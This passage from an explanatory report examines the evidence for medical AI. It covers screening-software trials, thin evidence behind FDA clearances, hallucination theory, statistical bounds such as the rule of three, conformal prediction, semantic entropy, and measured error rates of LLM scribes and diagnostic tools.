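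The gain in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. But although screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, only 11 fewer were found between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. Gommers and colleagues do not report whether fewer women died.

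Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do, with no more false alarms. That saving matters because breast radiologists are in short supply.

The software tested in a long trial may also be out of date by the time the trial ends. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

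### Black boxes with a licence

Transpara is a black box. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as a convolutional neural network with FDA and European authorisation. A network of this type passes an image through many layers of small filters. Each filter multiplies the values it receives by a set of numbers and passes the results to the next layer, until the last layer produces a score. Engineers choose the number of layers, but training sets the numbers, usually millions of them. As with an LLM, nobody can tell from these numbers why one mammogram scored 10 and another 4.

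The marks on suspicious areas show a radiologist where to look, so that she can judge the spot for herself, but they don't show what about the spot raised the score.

IDx-DR is easier to follow, up to a point, because it has separate detectors for different kinds of damage. Abràmoff and colleagues call this design "physiologically plausible" and argue that it makes the software more robust. But most of those detectors are themselves convolutional networks, trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. A doctor could learn that the software had found a haemorrhage, but not why it identified that particular red patch as one.

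So opacity alone has not kept AI out of diagnosis. The regulator accepted these products on the basis of measured error rates and a narrow intended use, and in most cases a clinician still reads the image.

### Thin evidence behind many clearances

IDx-DR and Transpara have much better evidence than most devices on the list. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that they identified as authorised up to 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main outcome was something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a linked trial.

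These counts are almost certainly too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, which can miss studies that began after clearance or took place abroad. Their breakdown includes no trials run solely in one country outside the United States, so it appears to leave out MASAI, a registered Swedish trial of software with FDA clearance. Even if the search missed nine out of ten trials, about three-quarters of the devices would still have no trial.

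Some devices don't need a trial that measures patient outcomes. Lee and Youn could not assign 465 of 1,094 radiology devices to one type of scan, because those devices were general software for processing or managing images. Demanding survival data for a program that lines up two scans would be excessive. The lack of evidence is more worrying for software that doctors use to determine whether disease is present.

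*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 22.8% of the cleared devices in that field had no clinical testing and relied on their technical or clinical similarity to a predicate. Another 68.6% had a retrospective analysis, in which researchers run the software on existing data. Only 8.6% had a formal clinical trial.

### When a classifier moves to a new hospital

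Retrospective tests can mislead because a classifier can learn features specific to the hospitals that supplied its images. The best-known demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018), which trained networks on X-rays from some US hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on the outside X-rays.

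Zech and colleagues also found that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in X-rays from one system than in those from the others, so a network could raise its score by recognising the hospital and guessing accordingly, but this would not help it diagnose patients elsewhere.

The black box is a real drawback here, because people who could read the network's reasoning might spot such a shortcut before anyone relied on it. But Zech and colleagues found the problem by testing at other hospitals, and a company can run the same kind of test without being able to explain its network.

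Performance still varies widely. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools results from studies published between 2015 and 2025. It measures performance by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer higher than one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.89, but the value in a new setting can be expected to fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

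Those studies differed in more than location, so the range does not isolate the effect of changing hospitals. Whatever the cause, a hospital buying the software could get results well below the published average, and the review sensibly recommends that each screening programme test the software on its own images first.

### One chest X-ray, two tools

Suppose the woman with chest pain now goes to hospital, where a chest X-ray shows a small collapse of the left lung and a cracked rib on the same side. The hospital is trying out two AI tools, one that detects collapsed lungs and a generative model that drafts the whole radiology report.

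The investigators count a hit if the detector flags her X-ray and a miss if it doesn't. They can't count the rib against it, because ribs are outside its intended use.

The draft report is much harder to mark, because hundreds of different reports on the same image would be fine. One radiologist might write "Small left pneumothorax. Left sixth rib fracture. Heart size normal." Another might describe a thin rim of air above the left lung, note that the heart and windpipe are in their usual places, and mention the rib last.

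A draft can also be wrong in many ways. It might put the collapse on the wrong side, leave out the rib, or report no change since her last X-ray when this is her first. It might call a small collapse large, which could lead to a chest drain she doesn't need.

Counting these errors isn't enough to judge the draft. If nine of its ten statements are true and the tenth names the wrong lung, a score of 90% is badly misleading. Comparing the wording with a radiologist's report is no more reliable, because "there is a left pneumothorax" and "there is no left pneumothorax" differ by one word. Someone has to decide how much each error matters, and reasonable radiologists will disagree about some of them.

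The draft also covers anything that might appear on the X-ray. In the earlier example, the company needed 100 X-rays showing a collapsed lung to measure sensitivity with the precision it wanted. For a report that might mention any of 50 findings, it would need 100 examples of each finding, and some findings are rare.

### A large model with fixed answers

Recent clearances suggest that regulators are open to large models as well as small, old-fashioned ones. *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc* (Hall, 2026) reports that the FDA gave 510(k) clearance to Aidoc's triage tool for CT scans in January 2026. The tool runs on a foundation model called CARE, but its job is to flag scans that may show one of 14 urgent conditions, which Aidoc says include appendicitis, a torn aorta, a blocked bowel and injuries to the liver, spleen and kidney.

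Whatever CARE's size, the tool in effect answers 14 yes-or-no questions about each scan, so investigators can score each answer as they would an ordinary classifier's. For the 11 conditions new in this clearance, average sensitivity was 97% and average specificity 98%, according to company figures in AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*.

Fixed answers also let a hospital estimate the combined error rate of several checks. If each of the 11 checks wrongly flags 2% of scans, and the mistakes are independent, about 20% of scans with none of these conditions would get at least one false flag. The true figure may well be lower, because one confusing scan can set off several checks. A similar calculation for a drafted report would first require an agreed list of possible errors.

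Aidoc had started with an even narrower tool. According to a company announcement, it was built on the same family of models and was cleared earlier to look only for rib fractures. Another company, DeepHealth, got clearance in September 2026 for a chest X-ray detector also built on a foundation model. It marks four categories of finding, one of which includes collapsed lungs, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

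The form of the output therefore seems to matter more than the size of the model. The tools' modest role probably also helped. Aidoc's software moves urgent scans up the queue and radiologists read the rest later, so when the software misses an urgent scan, the usual result is a delay in reading it.

AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures FDA breakthrough designation for CT triage tool* reported that Aidoc was also developing a feature that uses CARE to draft reports. The accuracy figures for triage would not apply to this feature, because a model might recognise appendicitis 97% of the time and still write a report that gets the patient's other findings wrong. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced that a competing drafting tool had obtained a breakthrough designation in November 2026. The designation brings priority review by the FDA but is not permission to sell.

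## Why can nobody guarantee that a generative model's medical answer is correct?

A computer can't prove a generative model's medical answers correct, because nobody has defined "correct" for a patient in a form that a computer can check. Testing can put an upper limit on the error rate, but only for questions like those in the test, and ruling out rare errors takes tens of thousands of cases. A company can measure how often its classifier misses a collapsed lung and give a margin of error, but nobody can do this for a model that answers whatever medical question a patient or doctor types. A statistical method called conformal prediction can guarantee that most answers contain no false claims, but often only by deleting much of what the model wrote.

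### Proof

A proof is the strongest available guarantee that an answer is correct. In 2026, AI systems produced mathematical proofs that computers checked with a program called Lean.

To use Lean, someone writes a theorem in a formal language, then its proof as a series of small steps. Lean checks that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it, and rejects the proof if any step fails. People can trust a black box's proof once Lean accepts it, without knowing how the AI found it. They still have to check that the formal theorem means what they intended, which is manageable because mathematical terms have exact definitions.

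The claim "this is the right treatment for this patient" has no formal statement that could be proved. Suppose a model tells the woman with chest pain to chew an aspirin. To prove that this is right, someone would first have to define "right", which could mean the best chance of survival or the fewest complications, and should also take her wishes into account. The proof would also need axioms about how her body will respond, but clinical trials mostly supply averages over many patients. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, note that formally defining meaning in the real world is still an open problem.

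A proof also depends on its premises. A programmer could formalise a narrow rule, such as "do not recommend aspirin to a patient with an aspirin allergy", and a computer could check the model's advice against the patient's record. Such checks can prevent some errors, but if the record lists no allergies because nobody asked about them, the advice will pass and may still harm the patient.

### Theories of hallucination

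Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, used mathematics to study the errors LLMs make. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that the usual ways of training and scoring LLMs reward guessing.

Developers train an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a huge body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model to give more useful answers.

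For pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any base model can serve as a judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and one can count a statement as valid if its probability is above a cut-off. If the model judges badly, it must also write badly:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{judge}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

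Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err<sub>judge</sub> is the model's error rate when judging whether statements are valid, on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and wrong statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining tends to make a base model well calibrated too, because otherwise a developer could improve its fit to the text just by rescaling its probabilities. So a well-fitted base model will make errors wherever it can't tell valid statements from wrong ones.

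"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example. No pattern lets a model work out a stranger's birthday, and only one of 365 possible dates is right. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result builds on the work of Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new.

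The 20% figure doesn't carry over to medicine, because many medical facts follow patterns. For example, drugs of the same class often share side effects, so a model can make a reasonable guess about one it has rarely seen. The dose of a rare drug for a patient with kidney failure is harder to infer from a pattern, as a birthday is, so a model is more likely to get it wrong.

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model that is only 10% sure still scores better on average by guessing. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are likely to get models that guess.

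Their remedy is to state a confidence level $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At a level of 75% the penalty is three points (the paper prints two, apparently a slip), and at 90% it is nine. A model that is 80% sure should answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

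Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, gave LLMs multiple-choice medical questions and found that here, too, even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped consistently, while using larger models or more elaborate prompts made little difference. These results fit the explanation that models learn to guess because of how people score them, but they don't show that scoring is the cause.

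Kalai and colleagues think that some models can avoid hallucinating. A program that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would be of little use to the woman with chest pain unless someone had already put her question in the database.

Xu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that no LLM can ever be free of hallucinations. They list every possible model and every possible question, and then construct a "truth" that contradicts each model at least once. With three models, it might look like this:

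| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constructed truth | No | Yes | No |

The true answer to question 1 is defined as the opposite of model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as the opposite of model 2's, and so on through the list of models. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question, however long the list gets. A slightly more elaborate construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many. More training data doesn't help, because the retrained model is also on the list.

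The proof by Xu and colleagues is valid, but it doesn't justify their conclusion that LLMs without external aids, such as knowledge bases or human control, can't be used automatically for any safety-critical decision. They defined the correct answers to contradict the models' answers, and there is no reason to think that medical facts follow this pattern. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that can use an outside source of knowledge.

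Being wrong about infinitely many questions may not matter much in practice either. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth is wrong about infinitely many, but fewer than one user in a million would get a wrong answer. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long the inputs will be, developers can push the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as they like.

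Suzuki and colleagues' result is a good answer to Xu and colleagues, but it doesn't guarantee anything about an existing model. It shows what would be possible with enough data, and nobody has shown that medicine has enough.

These theories also use "true" in a narrow sense. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. If every training document recommended an outdated treatment, a model that repeated the advice would not be hallucinating, but it could still harm a patient.

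### Testing and the rule of three

A hospital cannot use any of these theories to work out how often a particular model will be wrong about chest pain. Someone has to test the model. Suppose the hospital picks $n$ questions at random from those its patients ask, and clinicians find no errors in the model's answers. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the sample may by chance have left out questions the model gets wrong.

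If the true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of $n$ correct answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is almost exactly −3. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

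Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If a model makes no errors in 300 test cases, its error rate is probably below 1%. That may be good enough for draft letters that someone will check, but not for unsupervised advice about chest pain. Even with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that answered a million questions a year would give about 100 wrong answers annually.

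Marking free-text answers is slow, which makes large tests expensive. If a clinician needs ten minutes to check each answer, 30,000 answers take 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. The test by Xiao and colleagues had only 150 questions. The rule of three also applies only if the test finds no errors. If it finds one, the bound rises to about 4.7/$n$, so the hospital would need about 47,000 cases to show the same error rate of 1 in 10,000. Tests of current models usually find far more than one error.

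It also matters what counts as a case. A clinical note may contain 40 separate statements about symptoms, medicines, test results and plans. If each is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole note is free of errors is

$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67.$$

About one note in three would contain at least one error.

| Reliability of each statement | Notes of 40 statements with no errors |
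|---|---|
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 96% |
| 99.99% | 99.6% |

Real errors often cluster. If a scribe transcribes the wrong drug name, it may also get the dose and the reason for the prescription wrong. At the same reliability per statement, clustering leaves more notes free of errors, though never more than 99% of them in the first row. Many of the errors will also be trivial. Still, a tool that is 99% accurate per statement can make a mistake in a third of its notes.

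All these calculations assume that future questions resemble the ones in the test. This is reasonable for the eye classifier, which always gets retinal photographs of adults with diabetes. A chatbot might be asked about chest pain, a child's rash or a photograph of a pill bottle, and some users will ask about several things at once. Testers can't draw a random sample of questions that nobody has asked yet. Rewording one question 300 times doesn't help either, because the answers are not independent, and a model that gets one version wrong will probably get many of the others wrong.

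An average can also hide a high error rate in a small group of patients. If only three of the 300 questions came from pregnant women, three correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 63% in that group. The hospital would need another 300 questions from pregnant women to lower that bound to 1%.

The company behind the foundation model may also replace it with a newer version after the test. The newer version may well be better on average, but the 300 clean cases came from the old one, so strictly speaking, the hospital has to repeat the test. A locked classifier such as IDx-DR avoids this problem.

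### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also needs test cases with known answers, but it uses them to decide how much of a model's output to trust. It works for any model, including a black box. The simplest case is a classifier, such as the skin-lesion model in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect $n$ cases with known diagnoses that the model has never seen. The skin-lesion work used about 500.
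2. Give each case a score for how badly the model's output fitted the true diagnosis. For example, the score could be one minus the probability that the model gave to that diagnosis.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position $k$ as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up.

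4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis that would score no higher than the threshold.

The list will contain the true diagnosis with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. For example, with 99 cases and an error rate $\alpha$ of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new patient comes from the same population, her score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a bad model, but a bad model gives long lists, such as "melanoma, harmless mole or wart", which are of little use.

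This method suits questions with a fixed set of answers. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an LLM's predictions about critically ill patients, which hospitals can later check against who died. But nobody can list every acceptable paragraph about chest pain. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by deleting doubtful claims from a single answer.

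They use an LLM to split the answer into separate claims and then score each one. Their best scoring method asks the model the same question five more times and counts how often each claim comes back. Applied to the woman's question, the result might look like this:

| Claim in the answer | Fresh answers that repeat it |
|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 5 of 5 |
| Chew an aspirin while you wait | 4 of 5 |
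| Do not take aspirin if you are allergic to it | 2 of 5 |
| The pain is probably a pulled muscle | 1 of 5 |

To set the threshold, people first mark every claim in a set of earlier answers as true or false. For each answer, the researchers find the lowest threshold that would have removed all the false claims. They sort these thresholds and pick one using the same formula for $k$. When the filter checks a new answer, it deletes every claim that scores below the chosen threshold. The probability that all the remaining claims are true is at least $1-\alpha$.

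Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on short biographies written by GPT-4. Only about 25% of the biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On maths problems, it raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed only about 10% of the claims. These figures are rough because Mohri and Hashimoto marked only 50 answers per task by hand.

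The guarantee covers false statements but not omissions, which is a serious gap in medicine. With a cut-off of three, the filter would delete the last two claims in the table, removing both the false reassurance about a pulled muscle and the warning about allergies. The remaining claims would all be true, so the answer would count as correct even though it could harm a patient with an aspirin allergy.

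*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) tested the approach on several thousand medical questions, using the older model GPT-3.5. One question was how often people need a shingles vaccine. The filter had to delete almost all of the answer to guarantee with 90% probability that what remained contained no false claims. Lowering the guarantee to 63% kept almost the whole answer, but allowed up to a 37% chance of at least one false claim.

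Across the medical questions, the original filter kept an average of 24% of the claims at the 90% level, and a better scoring method raised this to 39%. Cherian and colleagues also let the guarantee vary from question to question so that most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. The stated probability that an answer contained no false claims then ranged from about 50% to 85%. These probabilities were well calibrated, so about 70% of the answers with a stated probability of around 70% contained no false claims.

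In this test, a claim counted as false if GPT-3.5 judged that a reference answer didn't support it, and an LLM had written some of the reference answers. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the statistical method works than of how accurate the medical advice was. A current model would probably make fewer false claims, so the filter would have less to delete.

The guarantee is also an average over all questions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are routine and 100 are urgent. If 95% of the routine answers and only 45% of the urgent ones are free of false claims, the overall figure is 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds. Cherian and colleagues warn that ordinary conformal methods can do systematically worse on the most safety-critical questions. Their version can give a separate guarantee for each group of questions if someone defines the groups in advance. No method can give a useful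 guarantee for each individual patient without strong assumptions about the data.

Conformal prediction also needs large tests. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem requires the permitted error rate, $\alpha$, to be at least $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of marked answers. Guaranteeing an error rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes at least 9,999 marked answers. With fewer, the method can guarantee that rate only by deleting everything in the model's answer.

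The guarantee can also fail when the model changes. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the threshold using claims by GPT-4, then applied it to other models' answers on biographies, maths problems and general questions. The share of answers free of false claims could fall below the promised level, most clearly on the maths problems. So a hospital that switched models would have to mark a new set of answers to reset the threshold.

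Chen and colleagues also replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the filter let too many of these through. Setting the threshold on answers with a similar share of false claims restored the promised level of correctness, but it left far more answers empty, and the usual measure counts an empty answer as correct.

Newer work relaxes the requirement that an answer contain no false claims. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which includes medical questions, also considers the false discovery rate, the share of the remaining claims that are false. Allowing a few false claims should let more of the answer be kept, but whether that is acceptable depends on which claims are false.

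### Semantic entropy

A hospital may settle for a warning that an answer looks unreliable. One well-known signal is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. When asked what the drug targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

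The method groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If a share $P_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_i P_i \log P_i.$$

The measure of variation in meaning is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they differ more. Its area under the curve for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). Measuring variation in wording instead gave 0.69.

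Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested this filtering on 706 questions about medical images. They asked two models each question 15 times and discarded the questions whose answers had an entropy above 0.3.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 706 questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
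| Questions left after filtering | 334 | 499 |
| Accuracy on those questions | 76.3% | 63.8% |

The filter clearly helped GPT-4o, but it removed more than half the questions. It was least useful on questions about abnormalities, where a radiologist would most want help. On one set of 125 such questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 13.6% to 36.4%, but the filter left only 11 questions.

The cut-off was also more lenient than it sounds. If nine of the 15 answers name one diagnosis and six name another, the entropy is 0.29 and the question still passes. A stricter cut-off would exclude such questions, but even fewer would then remain.

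No entropy cut-off can catch an error that the model repeats every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that five answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero, whether they are right or wrong. This happened in the radiology test, where GPT-4o confidently gave a wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee factual answers, because it can't detect systematic errors. After filtering, about 79 of GPT-4o's 334 remaining answers were wrong, and the entropy scores gave a radiologist no further warning about the errors that the model had repeated every time.

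## How often are generative models wrong in clinical work?

Published error rates for generative models range from under 2% of sentences in drafted consultation notes to about 75% of answers when general-purpose models interpret medical images. In the newest trials, a certified diagnostic LLM made doctors faster but no more accurate, and an LLM that checked clinicians' decisions improved their records without clearly benefiting patients. Most of these figures are for models that newer ones have since replaced, because trials often take a year or more to run and publish.

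### Notes and summaries

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They tried 18 combinations of prompt and workflow on 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

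| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

A doctor using such software would see errors more often than the percentages suggest. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% works out at about two hallucinations in every five notes, and a major one in every five or six notes. Major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations. The 3.45% omission rate is also lowered by counting greetings and asides that no note needs to record.

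Some of the 18 setups were much worse than others. In one, the LLM broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from those, which produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes. Another gave the LLM detailed instructions to record important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever, and to write "unknown" where information was missing. It produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes. A hospital therefore can't assume that one product's error rate applies to another, even if both use the same LLM.

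Notes written by people also contain errors. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of at least one error and four omissions per note, on average. The LLM's notes averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, so they were probably no worse overall. Asgari and colleagues also say that their better setups made fewer major errors than people do, but this is hard to check because the earlier research did not sort human errors by the harm they could cause. They worked at Tortus AI, a London company, and were testing their own software.

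Tests that start from finished transcripts leave out a step, because an ambient scribe first has to turn speech into text. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* measured the effect of this step with an automated score on 327 samples. By that score, 2.4% of the LLM's text was hallucinated when it worked from transcripts typed by people, 9.0% when it worked from the output of off-the-shelf speech recognition, and 2.5% when the speech recognition had been adapted to the task.

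Some of these mistakes are ones no human typist would make. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language clinic where the AI scribe turned pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, into "plantenzorg" (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. A doctor would spot either error at once. The same scribe also made an error that is easier to miss. After a patient had talked about past cancer treatment, it wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note.

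Studies in working clinics mostly rely on what staff notice. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, including drug allergies and blood pressures that nobody had mentioned. Roughly 9% of all respondents said hallucinations happened frequently. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that errors were infrequent, but the clinicians who used the scribe audited their own notes. Neither result gives an error rate per note, and clinicians who audit their own notes will tend to miss omitted details that they have also forgotten.

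Adding video may reduce omissions by AI scribes. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that processed video as well as sound in simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, about 2%, and only ten of those errors were omissions. The other errors included a serious one, in which the scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

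*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* is one of the few studies that grade an LLM's documents alongside those of clinicians. It covers the summaries that emergency doctors write when another team takes over a patient. Physicians' notes scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and 4.50 for patient safety, while the LLM's scored 4.52 and 4.06. The result is older and the gap may have closed, but it doesn't show that LLMs had already overtaken doctors at paperwork. In some settings, doctors' own records are an undemanding standard. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* notes that existing intensive care records very commonly leave out data.

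### Hallucination rates in other tasks

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, quotes hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Researchers get such different numbers partly because they count different things. A ten-sentence answer with one invented fact has a rate of 10% if they count sentences and 100% if they count answers.

The rates below for treatment advice come from *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* and, for stroke treatment, from *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*. The rates for diagnosis come from *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* and, for diagnosis from images, from *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*.

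| Task | What the rate measures | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation notes | Share of sentences | 1.5% |
| Cancer treatment advice | Share of answers, by model | 3.3% to 10.0% |
| Emergency stroke treatment | Average over six LLMs | 33.6% |
| Hard cases with gut symptoms | Share of answers, by model | 21.3% to 62.7% |
| Interpreting medical images | Share of answers, by model | 51.7% to 82.8% |

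The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0, all since superseded, so these rates don't describe current models. The order of the tasks is more informative than the rates themselves. A model writing a note is given the facts, while a model diagnosing an obscure disease has to supply many of them itself. In the imaging test, the models mostly reported findings that weren't in the image. Giving them the patient's clinical details cut the overall rate from 83.5% to 67.4%, still far too high for a clinic.

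Advice with few hallucinations can still be incomplete. In the cancer test, OpenAI's o1-preview had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%, but reviewers rated only 36% of its answers as completely or mostly comprehensive. In the stroke test, the LLMs omitted information more often (38.5%) than they invented it. Dividing the work among several cooperating LLMs reduced omissions to 24.5% and hallucinations to 20.6%.

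Many researchers don't count generative models' errors. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviewed 11 studies and found that only two reported a hallucination or error rate.

### Doctors with a model to consult

The most recent trial of diagnosis tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based assistant that doctors in Europe can already buy. It received the European Union's CE mark for medical use in March 2025. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomised 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases with or without the assistant.

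| | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis in top three | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with Prof. Valmed | 33.3% | 49.2% | 94 seconds |
| Doctors without it | 35.0% | 39.2% | 206 seconds |
| Prof. Valmed alone | 33.3% | 47.6% | |

The doctors with Prof. Valmed worked more than twice as fast and were about as accurate. Their lead of ten percentage points on the top-three measure could easily be due to chance. All three cases were uncommon diseases, and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists, so the low scores don't mean doctors get two-thirds of ordinary diagnoses wrong. With just three cases, choosing different diseases could also have changed the result considerably.

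The doctors' overconfidence is more worrying. After using Prof. Valmed, they rated their confidence at 57% on average, but only 33% of their first diagnoses were right. Doctors without the tool were also overconfident.

An older trial produced the well-known finding that an LLM alone can outscore doctors who have access to it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported the trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, they gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six cases, and half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, compared with a median of 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups of doctors ran from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better.

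The 92% comes from only three runs through six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. The doctors and GPT-4 also earned points for listing evidence for and against each of three possible diagnoses and for proposing next steps, so the score isn't a rate of correct diagnoses. An LLM can fill in every box of such a form in seconds, which probably gave it an advantage over a doctor with limited time.

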